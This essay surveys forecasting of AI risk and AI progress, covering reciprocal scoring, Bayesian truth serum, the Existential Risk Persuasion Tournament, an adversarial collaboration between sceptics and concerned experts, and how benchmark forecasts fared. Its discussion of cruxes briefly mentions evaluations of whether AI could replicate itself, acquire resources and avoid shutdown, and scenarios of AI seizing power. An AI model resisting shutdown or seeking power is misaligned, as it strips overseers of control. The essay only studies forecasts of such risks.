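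The precautionary principle holds that society should guard against grave harms before the evidence is conclusive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, some of its advocates say that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a catastrophe with the lower figure as if it had the higher one. Pinsent objected because he expects people to say 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, and the few who err downwards would have little effect on a median. He may be right about how people report their beliefs, but the beliefs themselves can be too low, for the reason Ord and colleagues give.

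How accurate a forecast has to be depends on the decision. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss worth $1,000 trillion, it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above one in a million. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 5% should both buy it, so they can follow Taleb's advice without settling their disagreement. But if ten such precautions compete for a budget that covers three, they have to rank the risks, which means knowing which are larger and by roughly how much. Mistaking a 0.1% risk for a 1% risk doesn't affect the ranking if they make the same proportional error about all the risks. Researchers can at least test how well people judge the relative size of risks by asking about lightning, wasps and falling fridges.

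## Rewarding forecasts that cannot yet be scored

A prize for the best forecast about 2100 gives people little reason to work on their forecasts now. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid in 74 years is worth about $27 today, and most of today's forecasters won't live to collect it.

For extinction, the prize also encourages the wrong answer. Suppose an organiser turns the Brier rule into a payment, so that someone who gives extinction a probability f receives 1 − f² dollars if humanity survives and 1 − (1 − f)² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% should then say 5%. But nobody can collect the second payment, so the forecaster really expects

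0.95 × (1 − f²),

which is highest when f is zero. The rule now pays everyone to call extinction impossible, whatever they believe.

A flat fee removes that temptation but doesn't reward effort. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying people for predicting what other good forecasters say, which the organiser can check within days.

### Two teams that predict each other

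Reciprocal scoring has four steps:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and randomly assigns them to two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. The members of each team share evidence and discuss the question among themselves.
3. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast.
4. The organiser pays people more the closer they came, usually measured by the squared distance.

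If the second team's median is 2%, a member of the first team who said 3% has a squared error of 1, and one who said 6% has a squared error of 16. Researchers call skill at predicting other people's forecasts intersubjective accuracy. The second team's forecasts are predictions of the first team's median, so nobody's payment depends on whether the event happens.

Members of the two teams therefore need to choose the same answer without talking. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why that answer could be the truth. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

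Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three choose the same number, none can gain by switching alone, so each answer is an equilibrium.

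If Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, those two can win only by doing it too, so the lazy equilibria disappear. This works if the prize justifies the effort and if everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer.

That second condition is doubtful for AI risk. Carlsmith estimated a risk of about 5% from his argument about power-seeking AI, while Soares, who reviewed the argument, estimated 77%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% but knows that most of the other team will say less than 1% earns more by saying less than 1%.

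Published estimates cause a related problem. In a formal version of the argument, Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Their best answer is then

f = (αA + πB) / (α + π),

where A is the forecaster's estimate of the truth, B is the average answer she expects from others, and α and π are the weights she puts on truth and prize. If A equals B, she reports what she believes. The model makes them equal by giving each forecaster her own unbiased evidence and no information that everyone shares.

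But real forecasters read the same reports. Suppose a well-known estimate is 5%, a forecaster's own research suggests 1%, and she trusts both equally, so A is 3%. She expects other forecasters' research to suggest 3% on average, and expects them to combine it with the same 5%, so B is 4%. If α and π are equal, she reports 3.5%, and a larger prize moves her report towards 4%. If she thinks the others are making this calculation too, B moves closer to 5%. A large prize could therefore make forecasters work harder and also rely more on the well-known estimate.

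Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer in advance and skip the research. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, watching the discussions, and using more than two teams so that nobody knows whose forecasts will count.

Useful evidence that only one person has found is harder to deal with, because using it moves that person's forecast away from the other team's. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to convince enough teammates to move the team's median.

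### What the experiments tested

Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave impossible answers. They asked participants to predict ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group competed to come closest to the real outcomes, and another to come closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

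The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the control group's average. Lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average error.

| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
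| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two groups with accuracy prizes did about equally well on best guesses (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. The group paid for outcomes did better on the whole range, from each person's 5th percentile to their 95th (p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the measure penalises every percentile for its distance from the outcome, which favours people who give ranges that are too narrow.

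The experiment is good evidence that people try about as hard when they are scored against a skilled panel's forecasts as when they are scored against actual outcomes. It is much weaker evidence for using the method on questions about extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a month, so their own forecasts would soon be checked against what happened, whereas two teams making forecasts for 2100 can be scored only against each other.

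A second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast was 280,000 total deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The country reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. So teams can agree about which policies work best even when their forecasts of total deaths are far too low.

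In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

### Bayesian truth serum

The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published a method in 2004 that gives people with unusual opinions less reason to hide them. In his Bayesian truth serum, all respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer earns

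ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than people expected earn points, even if most of the group disagrees with them. Respondents earn separate points for predicting the shares well.

Suppose a group is asked whether the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is above 1%. Everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of the group privately think it is, and that the two cases are equally likely. A woman who thinks so should treat her own opinion as evidence that it is common. She raises her probability for the 60% case to three quarters and predicts that 50% will say yes. A man who doesn't think so lowers his probability for that case to one third and predicts 33%. If everyone else is honest, the scores are as follows.

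| | If 60% say yes | If 20% say yes | Average, as she sees it | Average, as he sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | **0.11** | −0.28 |
| Saying no | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | **0.05** |

The two forecasters each expect to do better by giving their true answer, hers yes and his no, so both should be honest. In reciprocal scoring, she would do better by saying no whenever she expected the other team's median to be below 1%.

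Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. But the method assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs (here, that the two cases are equally likely). People who disagree about AI often also disagree about what other people think. The method also rewards only honesty, so a group can answer honestly and still be wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

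The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the XPT, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some online summaries swap the two figures.) The tournament ran in four stages between June and October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments and revised their answers.

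The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for their own probabilities on long-run questions and, separately, for predictions of what the others would say. It paid bonuses to people who predicted the others well and wrote persuasive explanations. Because the two answers were separate, nobody had to hide an unusual opinion to win. But the institute could check only the predictions about other people, not participants' own probabilities, which include the extinction probabilities in the headlines.

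The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe of any kind by then, the medians were 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts.

Months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and ran little risk of the embarrassment of soon being proved wrong.

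The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another would have preferred calls to written threads. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to explain the case for worry had left by the end.

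### Links to effective altruism

About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. The movement includes many people worried about AI, and the organisers recruited partly through its online forum, with a notice called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. A different sample of AI researchers might well have given a median below 3%.

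The nuclear forecasts suggest that the movement's opinions aren't the whole explanation. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, had put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at only 0.1%, far below his figure for AI. If the experts had simply absorbed such views, they should have differed from the superforecasters much more on AI than on nuclear war. But the ratios were about the same. The experts' 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure, and their 3% for AI was 7.9 times. The gap in percentage points was larger for AI, but both groups thought extinction from nuclear war much less likely than extinction from AI, which left less room for a gap.

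The groups seem to differ more generally, since participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons. People may choose to study a danger because it already worries them, which would raise experts' estimates in any field. The institute can't separate this effect from the movement's influence using the meetup figures. It would have to compare experts in the same field who had and hadn't attended a meetup.

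### Whether good predictors of opinion are right about risk

Forecasters with high intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure put the risk of extinction at 0.4% and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The gap between superforecasters and experts was therefore less than one percentage point in the top fifth, compared with 25 points in the bottom fifth.

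The figures of 0.4% and 1.1% might be the most accurate. People who predict others well may have read more carefully and understood more of the arguments, and the 2021 experiment linked matching a good panel with accuracy.

But the pattern could also appear if intersubjective accuracy were unrelated to knowledge of extinction. Many people assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%, one forecaster believes 0.01%, another believes 30%, and each predicts that the others agree with them. The first is wrong by about 1 percentage point and the second by 29. Squaring these errors, as in the 2021 studies, makes the second more than 800 times as large as the first. Measured by ratio, the first forecaster does worse, because 0.01% is a hundredth of the median and 30% is only 30 times the median. Neither measure uses the true risk, so the second forecaster would have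 the larger squared error even if the risk really was 30%.

A forecaster who believed the probability was 30% and knew this was unusual could still have predicted the median correctly, but apparently few did. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This counts slightly against them, because they misjudged something they could have learned about, though it may only mean that they spend their time with people who share their worries. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme only for the long run, so their short-range answers gave no similar reason to doubt them.

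Accuracy on real events would be a better test, and so far accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions shows no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. One commenter noted that three of the forecasters or groups the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out for strong records, including Metaculus, gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that social ties could explain the pattern. Someone who started at 5% might reasonably lower their estimate a little because of the intersubjective results, but those results can't justify dividing the bottom group's numbers by 18 or 29.

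### The adversarial collaboration

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that participants failed to converge simply because many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people to discuss only AI.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

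| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The group's small drop was therefore not mainly due to the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding or lack of effort. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

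"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which AI takes all power from a large, prosperous human population wouldn't count, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Christiano's.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions, usually to be answered by 2030, that would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing.

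Averaged over both possible answers, learning the result would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. However, a gap measured in percentage points barely reflects the tenfold rise in the sceptics' odds that would follow a yes.

Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities were not very informative about catastrophe for either group.

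For at least half the people in each group, some question was 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

The rest of the gap comes largely from expectations about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median date at which sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned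 group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) noted that the two groups were much closer about the next thousand years than about the period to 2100. Sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing, but the two questions also covered different outcomes. Some sceptics may have been thinking of widespread misery, which the question about 2100 left out. Asking both groups about the same outcomes by 2100 and by 3000 would show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period.

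The sceptics still thought the problem was important despite their low numbers. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though some may follow their friends.

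## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI yet, but the people who make such forecasts have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and other things whose outcomes are now known. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though there are enough exceptions that simply shifting their AGI forecasts earlier would be risky.

### The first 38 answers from the XPT

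By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered weapons, clean energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned in 2022 to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

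| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better on all four. Better language models were behind all four results, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. Treating them as a single surprise and using the averages gives odds of only about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

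Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and clean energy, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore owe as much to a general optimism about technology as to their knowledge.

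Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend. But they did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The lack of correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk is fairly weak evidence, because scores depended partly on knowledge of hydrogen prices. A larger set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by nine, while a no would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only 1.09.

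### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year. The 421 respondents, recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, expected unusually fast progress, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

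| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
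| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two starting scores appear where OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while the survey was still open. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but those for Cybench were too low and those for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because regulators and the public might take them as a sign of danger. They expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench Verified because it featured in so many product announcements.

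Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey's starting figure, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which is still $8 billion too low.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

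Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The accuracy of the year's benchmark forecasts therefore did not support either group's date for HLMI.

### LEAP and Todd's comparison

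LEAP's panelists, a broader group, did worse. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute will score the forecasts against a result of at least 33%.

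Todd, a member of the panel, compared several of its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, and it got there in April. Most also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

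Todd forecast faster progress than most, but after joining LEAP in August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be only 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, as the AI Digest respondents had predicted months before Todd made his forecast, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd says he guessed too low because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He says he also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on an exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

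Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may take years to validate the proof, but Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027 at 7%. As late as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening in 2026 at only 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

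Todd concludes that AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. His ranking covers only 18 months and relies on few questions, many of them about closely related abilities. He includes forecasts in which he did badly, and experts also did better than superforecasters on AI in the XPT. Both facts make it less likely that he chose cases to vindicate people who, like him, expected fast progress.

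### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders' predictions look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks some of the loudest public claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four were wrong because the predicted change had not come in time:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.
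- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Of the five predictions, only the Olympiad gold medal was correct. Five famous claims are a poor sample, because people tend to remember bold predictions, which fail more often. Todd's verdict is more favourable. He suggests that when a company leader said something would take six months, a listener would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months. The list is compatible with this view, because someone who predicts the right thing but underestimates the time by a factor of three will miss every deadline they set.

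The most detailed test of a fast forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The graders converted the scenario's quantitative predictions into measures of pace, with 50% meaning progress half as fast as predicted. Overall, they found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. AI 2027 was published in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 49 months, in the middle of 2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it further unless automated research made up the difference.

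The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58–66% when each category counts equally, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when each prediction counts equally. They preferred the category figures.

Their measure of coding uplift is particularly hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because it was made before METR published a study showing that AI was slowing some programmers down. The estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the original one for early 2025, so uplift seems to have hardly grown, but this is because the starting point was wrong. One of the graders made a similar point in a reply to Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the low score, and added that revenue was ahead of the scenario. In AI 2027, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of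 $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's real figure at about $65 billion.

Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts and estimates that, overall, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Some lag is roughly what its authors should have expected, because the scenario used their most likely dates rather than their medians, which were later.

Forecasters overestimated some kinds of progress before 2022 too. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, published research and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined AI researchers' 2016 predictions about 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks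 in several periods, but they have not always underestimated AI progress in general.

### What a missed benchmark says about AGI and extinction

Suppose a LEAP panelist whose forecast for AGI is 2050 learns that benchmarks have improved twice as fast as they expected. Halving the remaining 24 years would move the forecast to 2038, which would make sense if AGI were delayed only by a lack of the abilities that benchmarks measure. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and a panelist who measured progress by those effects would keep the 2050 date.

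Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree partly about which measure to use. Epoch AI explains that people can have long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress, if they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI does real work. Revenue has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, which is some evidence against this view, since customers presumably pay for AI because it is useful.

Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for the repeated underestimates. Forecasters may have made one large mistake about 2022 to 2026, since AI abilities tend to improve together, and that mistake need not happen again. Or the superforecasters' usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly for AI, where forecasters who relied on a big idea such as scaling laws did better. The second explanation is a reason to expect more underestimates. A few more years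 of forecasts should help distinguish the two explanations, particularly because many forecasters have now adopted the faster trend.

Errors in benchmark forecasts have even less bearing on forecasts of extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimate of extinction risk from 0.12% to only about 0.13%, unless the earlier arrival of such AI also made them more worried.

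A reader might also lose some trust in anyone who misjudged AI so badly. Someone who gives equal weight to the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI-caused extinction and the experts' 3% would put the risk at about 1.7%. Counting the benchmark results fully, at odds of 2.5 to 1 in favor of the experts, would raise that to about 2.3%. Odds of 65 to 1 would still only bring it close to 3%. The XPT results give no reason to count the benchmark results fully, since participants' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their views on extinction.

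### Checking how beliefs move

Forecasts about 2100 can't be compared with outcomes yet, but anyone can examine how a forecaster revises them. A rational forecaster should expect their next revision to be zero on average, as with the branches of a conditional tree.

In a 2021 paper, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a second test from this. Write πₜ for the probability after revision t, and measure uncertainty by π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at complete certainty. For a rational forecaster who starts at π₀ and ends at π_T,

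average of Σ(πₜ − πₜ₋₁)² = average of [π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T)].

The left side is the total squared movement and the right side is the fall in uncertainty. In a single revision, the new probability equals the old one on average, so the average squared change is the average of the new probability's square minus the square of the old probability. The average fall in π(1 − π) is the same quantity. Adding up all the revisions gives the formula.

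In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the Metaculus Cup, the site's summer tournament for human and AI forecasters. An AI won on 5 September. Going from 15% to 100% is a squared movement of 0.85², or 0.7225, which is nearly six times the fall in uncertainty of 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275.

This doesn't show that 15% was a bad forecast. If a human had won, the movement would have been 0.15², or 0.0225, much less than the fall in uncertainty. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

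0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275,

exactly as the formula requires. The test only works on averages over many questions. Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or started out too confident, and too little suggests that they react too slowly.

Questions about AI rarely supply enough independent cases to test whether forecasters update rationally. A new model can raise a forecaster's probabilities on 20 questions in one day, and counting those changes as 20 independent revisions would greatly exaggerate the evidence. On a question that hasn't resolved yet, someone who moves from 10% to 20% and then to 35% has a total squared movement of 0.0325, but their uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has risen from 0.09 to 0.2275. That pattern is unusual for a rational forecaster only if it happens across many separate questions.

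A long run of revisions in one direction can be consistent, even if it looks suspicious. A forecaster's revisions should average zero, but increases and decreases don't have to be equally common. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and think there is a 20% chance that progress will stall in the coming year. A stall would cut the estimate to 8%, and a year without one would raise it to 48%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 40%, so the forecaster is consistent despite having an 80% chance of raising their estimate. If the evidence that progress hasn't stalled arrives gradually, they may make a dozen small increases in a row.

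Recent forecasts have mostly moved toward larger or earlier effects from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters on LEAP had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in each of its 2026 updates, though Kokotajlo and colleagues stressed in April that they had said they would update in both directions, and their previous change had been to later dates. In August, Lifland and colleagues described their latest change as slight. If each update were equally likely to go either way, three would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The test also doesn't directly apply to changes in median dates, and some of these changes came from new methods or conditions.

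The runs of upward revisions suggest that many forecasters reacted too slowly, especially since the resolved questions point the same way. But LEAP and the AI Futures Project were responding to much of the same news, so their revisions are not independent evidence of this. A forecaster whose own record leads them to expect another upward revision should make it immediately.

### AI systems as forecasters

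AI could eventually supply the large numbers of forecasts that such tests need. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and humans on two types of questions. ForecastBench generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. It was the first to beat the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether it matched superforecasters' overall accuracy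 gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data fit equal accuracy well. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, which is also too high to rule out equal accuracy but doesn't establish it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises several objections, some of them strong, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated, although research has shown that they do better in teams. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get many attempts, which means that their best result will partly reflect luck.

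Another objection is that some AI systems may be copying the market. When ForecastBench showed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that repeats the price matches the market's accuracy without any forecasting skill. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but this improved their Brier score by only about 0.006.

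AI forecasting systems can't all be just copying market prices. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, which bets where its AI disagrees with the market, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June, and that a developer at the startup Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Copying prices can't produce profits like these, but luck can, and people hear less about the bots that lose money. A better test would measure how accurate each system is when its forecast differs from the market price, or would hide the price from it.

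Results are also close in contests with up-to-date human forecasts. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a separate series between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, and the last lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best humans on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete, though he works with Preseen.

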